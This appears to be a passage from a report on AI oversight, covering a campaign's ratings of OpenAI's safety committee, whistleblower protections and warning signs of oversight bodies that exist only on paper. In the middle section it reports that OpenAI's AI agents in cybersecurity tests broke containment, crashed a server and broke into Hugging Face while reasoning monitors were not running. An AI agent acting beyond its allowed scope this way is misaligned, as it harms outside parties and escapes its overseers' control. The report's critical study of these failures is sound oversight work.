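| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 |

The campaign is hostile to OpenAI, but its assessment was restrained. It did not declare a definite breach of any commitment, and it rated the committee's power to require safeguards as "compliant" because of Kolter's testimony. The "presumed" ratings mostly mean that nothing public suggests a problem, which is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour.

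The campaign's main evidence of poor oversight is the run-up to the Hugging Face break-in. On June 27 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the tests involved, and the company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in.

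All this is good evidence that the company made mistakes, but weaker evidence about the committee, because the campaign acknowledges that it doesn't know whether anyone told the directors about the earlier failures. The directors should be able to explain why the tests resumed if they knew about those failures. Otherwise, the reporting line to them failed when they most needed it.

The other evidence concerns the foundation's capacity and independence. It made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive in September. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers, and the campaign says six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Asked whether the foundation had staff for safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that it was a "grantmaking organization"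 and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaign reads this as a sign that the foundation's leaders neglect its oversight role, but a board can oversee safety without doing the research itself.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the assessment, so the only sources for its position are Kolter's testimony and earlier statements. The company said the committee would oversee the investigation of the break-in, and in August it announced new safeguards and a revision of its *Preparedness Framework*. The campaign credits the company for recognising the problem but objects that the rules came after the incident instead of preventing it.

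OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a few documents. The campaign asks for the contract terms on the committee's approval right and the foundation board's written resolution on its authority. It also asks for the dates of the delays, the size of the committee's staff and budget, and when the committee heard about each incident. OpenAI must publish an annual report on its mission, and the first was due soon after the campaign wrote. Readers should check it for these facts before relying on the September ratings.

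### What staff can reveal

Employees may know about a skipped review long before a director or an evaluator does. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in other industries, whistleblowers brought 40% of fraud to light, against 16.5% for internal audit. The guide argues for stronger legal protection, and its figures concern fraud, where employees usually know that a law forbids what they have seen. An AI researcher who worries about a rushed test may have no such law to cite. The comparison also leaves out the problems that auditors prevent. Still, it is a good reason for a company with an internal audit team to have a reporting channel as well.

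The Bing tests in India are a documented case of staff knowledge exposing a gap in a review process. Daniel Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but he named a product, a country and a board, so it could be checked, and Microsoft had to withdraw its denial. The account became public about two years after the tests, too late for the Deployment Safety Board to do anything about them.

An internal channel could have been faster if employees trusted it. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel independent of executives and the company's lawyers, preferably under the board's control, with an option to report straight to directors. SB 53 already requires regular updates to the person reporting and to directors, but people may still be reluctant to use a channel that management runs.

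Money and immigration status also discourage employees from reporting concerns. Self-reported figures in the guide put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Existing whistleblower laws don't explicitly protect that equity, which is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. A foreign employee who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country. The guide proposes extending protection to contractors and outside evaluators, which would help an embedded assessor who found something alarming but had agreed to keep it confidential.

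A published count of whistleblower reports would be as ambiguous as a count of overrides. It would help only if readers also knew whether employees are aware of the reporting channel and trust it.

### Signs that a body exists only on paper

Any one of these signs is a reason to ask more questions, not proof. OpenAI's committee shows more than one of them and has still delayed models.

- **Work starts before the review.** Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the tests.
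- **Nobody can show when the body learned of a serious problem.** It is unclear whether OpenAI's committee knew about the earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face.
- **The body has powers but no visible staff.** The OpenAI Foundation has no publicly known staff for overseeing the company.
- **The approval records a conclusion without the reason for it.** METR agreed with Anthropic that risk was low, but mainly because of limits on the models' capabilities that may not last.
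- **Outsiders may examine the models but not the body's decisions.** The announced scopes of OpenAI's four pilots don't include its review committees.
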